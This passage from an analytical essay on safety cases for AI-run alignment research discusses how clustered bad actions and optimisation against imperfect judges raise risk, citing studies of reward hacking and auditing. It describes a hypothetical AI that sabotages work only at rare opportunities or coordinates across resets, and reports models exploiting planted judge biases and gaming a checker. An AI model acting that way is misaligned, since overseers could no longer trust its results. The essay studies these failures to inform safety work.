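| How bad actions arise | Average number | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Each action goes wrong independently | 10 | about 2 in 10 million |
| A 1% chance of 1,000 bad actions, otherwise none | 10 | 1% |
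| Independent batches of ten | 10 | about 8% |
| A one-in-three chance of exactly 30, otherwise none | 10 | 33% |

The average is the same in every row, but the risk in the second row is more than 40,000 times the risk in the first. The second row could describe a system that sabotages its work only when it recognises a rare opportunity. The third could describe an agent that repeats each undetected mistake ten times, which requires no bad intent.

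Systematic error makes clustering likely, because training won't discourage any kind of false result that the judge can't recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that AI systems with the same weights and training data may make more correlated errors than separate people would. A developer therefore has least reason to expect the reassuring case in the first row.

The last row is the worst case for this average. If a developer knows only the average, the risk can be as high as the average divided by *Z*, here 10/30. Keeping the risk below 1% without any assumption about clustering would require an average of at most 0.3 bad actions, or an ε of 0.015%. To support that figure by testing, researchers would need to check about 20,000 independent, representative actions and find no errors.

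If a single action could cause the harm, the requirement would be 30 times stricter, and testing it would take about 600,000 error-free checks. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings. They have some hope that people make fewer mistakes about the most serious actions, which would leave mostly harmless errors, but they offer no evidence.

*Z* is also hard to estimate. Further training might teach the agent to do more damage with each action, so that it needs fewer of them. Many slightly misleading statements, none of them false, could add up to sabotage without counting as errors. If the agent can coordinate across resets, three runs with ten bad actions each are enough. "Action" also needs a definition, because the same day's work could be counted as 2,000 commands or 50 experiments.

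As a further check in the safety case, the developers use the finished paper only if it passes every one of several debates. As with panels of judges, the extra debates add little if they all miss the same kinds of error.

### Small errors under strong optimisation

The calculation so far treats ε as fixed, but optimisation can turn a tiny error rate into a large one. Take a judge who scores 99.9% of a model's answers perfectly. The other 0.1% contain a flaw that the judge mistakes for brilliance, so these answers get the highest scores of all. The simplest form of optimisation is to have the model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping a flawed answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

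| Answers written | Chance that the winner is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Choosing the best of *n* answers can make an answer at most *n* times as common, so the error rate is at most *n* × ε, as in the earlier inequality. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, since it can turn a rare kind of answer into the usual one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied both kinds of optimisation in language models. It used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human labels and trained others to predict its verdicts. Optimising too hard against these imitations lowered the gold-standard score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* similarly found that, across a wide range of simulated environments, true performance often fell once optimisation of an imperfect reward passed a critical point. It also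 proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this fall.

There is little theoretical reason to trust a low average error. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier work in which a few situations with wrong rewards can lead to almost the worst possible regret, which is the gap between what the trained system achieves and the best it could have achieved. For example, an agent might move among 1,000 situations, one of which wrongly gives the maximum reward. The reward is accurate in 99.9% of situations, but an agent that can stay in any situation will spend all its time in the one where the reward is wrong.

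Large errors can also be fairly harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on Python exercises and sometimes reversed the test results for all its answers to a question. Reversing them 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, though the true loss could plausibly be almost three. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The researchers chose new reversals each time a question was repeated, so there was no consistent blind spot for the model to learn to exploit. When they replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors have patterns, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a larger judge and to 0.704 with a smaller one.

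Even consistent errors don't always do harm. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a standard set of programming tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong. Training on the standard set inflated the reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The model evidently didn't learn to produce more of the wrongly accepted programs.

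Predicting which errors a model will exploit would be useful. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy followed how much a trigger raised the reward multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a kind of answer that the model never produces. A judge's weakness can therefore stay harmless through one model's training and become serious when a later model happens to produce answers that exploit it.

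Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in model judges. The models being trained exploited six of the eight, after 68 to 478 steps. Several of those six would have looked harmless in a short trial run.

In a simple simulation with a fixed checker, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. Accuracy improved when the share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. The reward rose in all three cases. These percentages are specific to the simulation, but the 30% case illustrates why a developer can't infer from early progress that an error rate is safe.

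They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, and 2.2% were correct.

Properly checking some of the accepted answers helped greatly. Moya and colleagues used these audits to push the model away from wrong answers without reducing its overall rate of acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct, and when they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were. The flaw was a single trick that the model used constantly, so even a small sample would have contained many examples of it. Egashira and colleagues needed much more checking. Gupta and Joshi report that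 using a perfect checker on every tenth training step turned stalled learning into slow learning, but preventing collapse took one on every second step.

In both experiments, a program supplied the right answers. An audit of AI research would have to rely on experts with more time instead. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate audits can weaken the correction.
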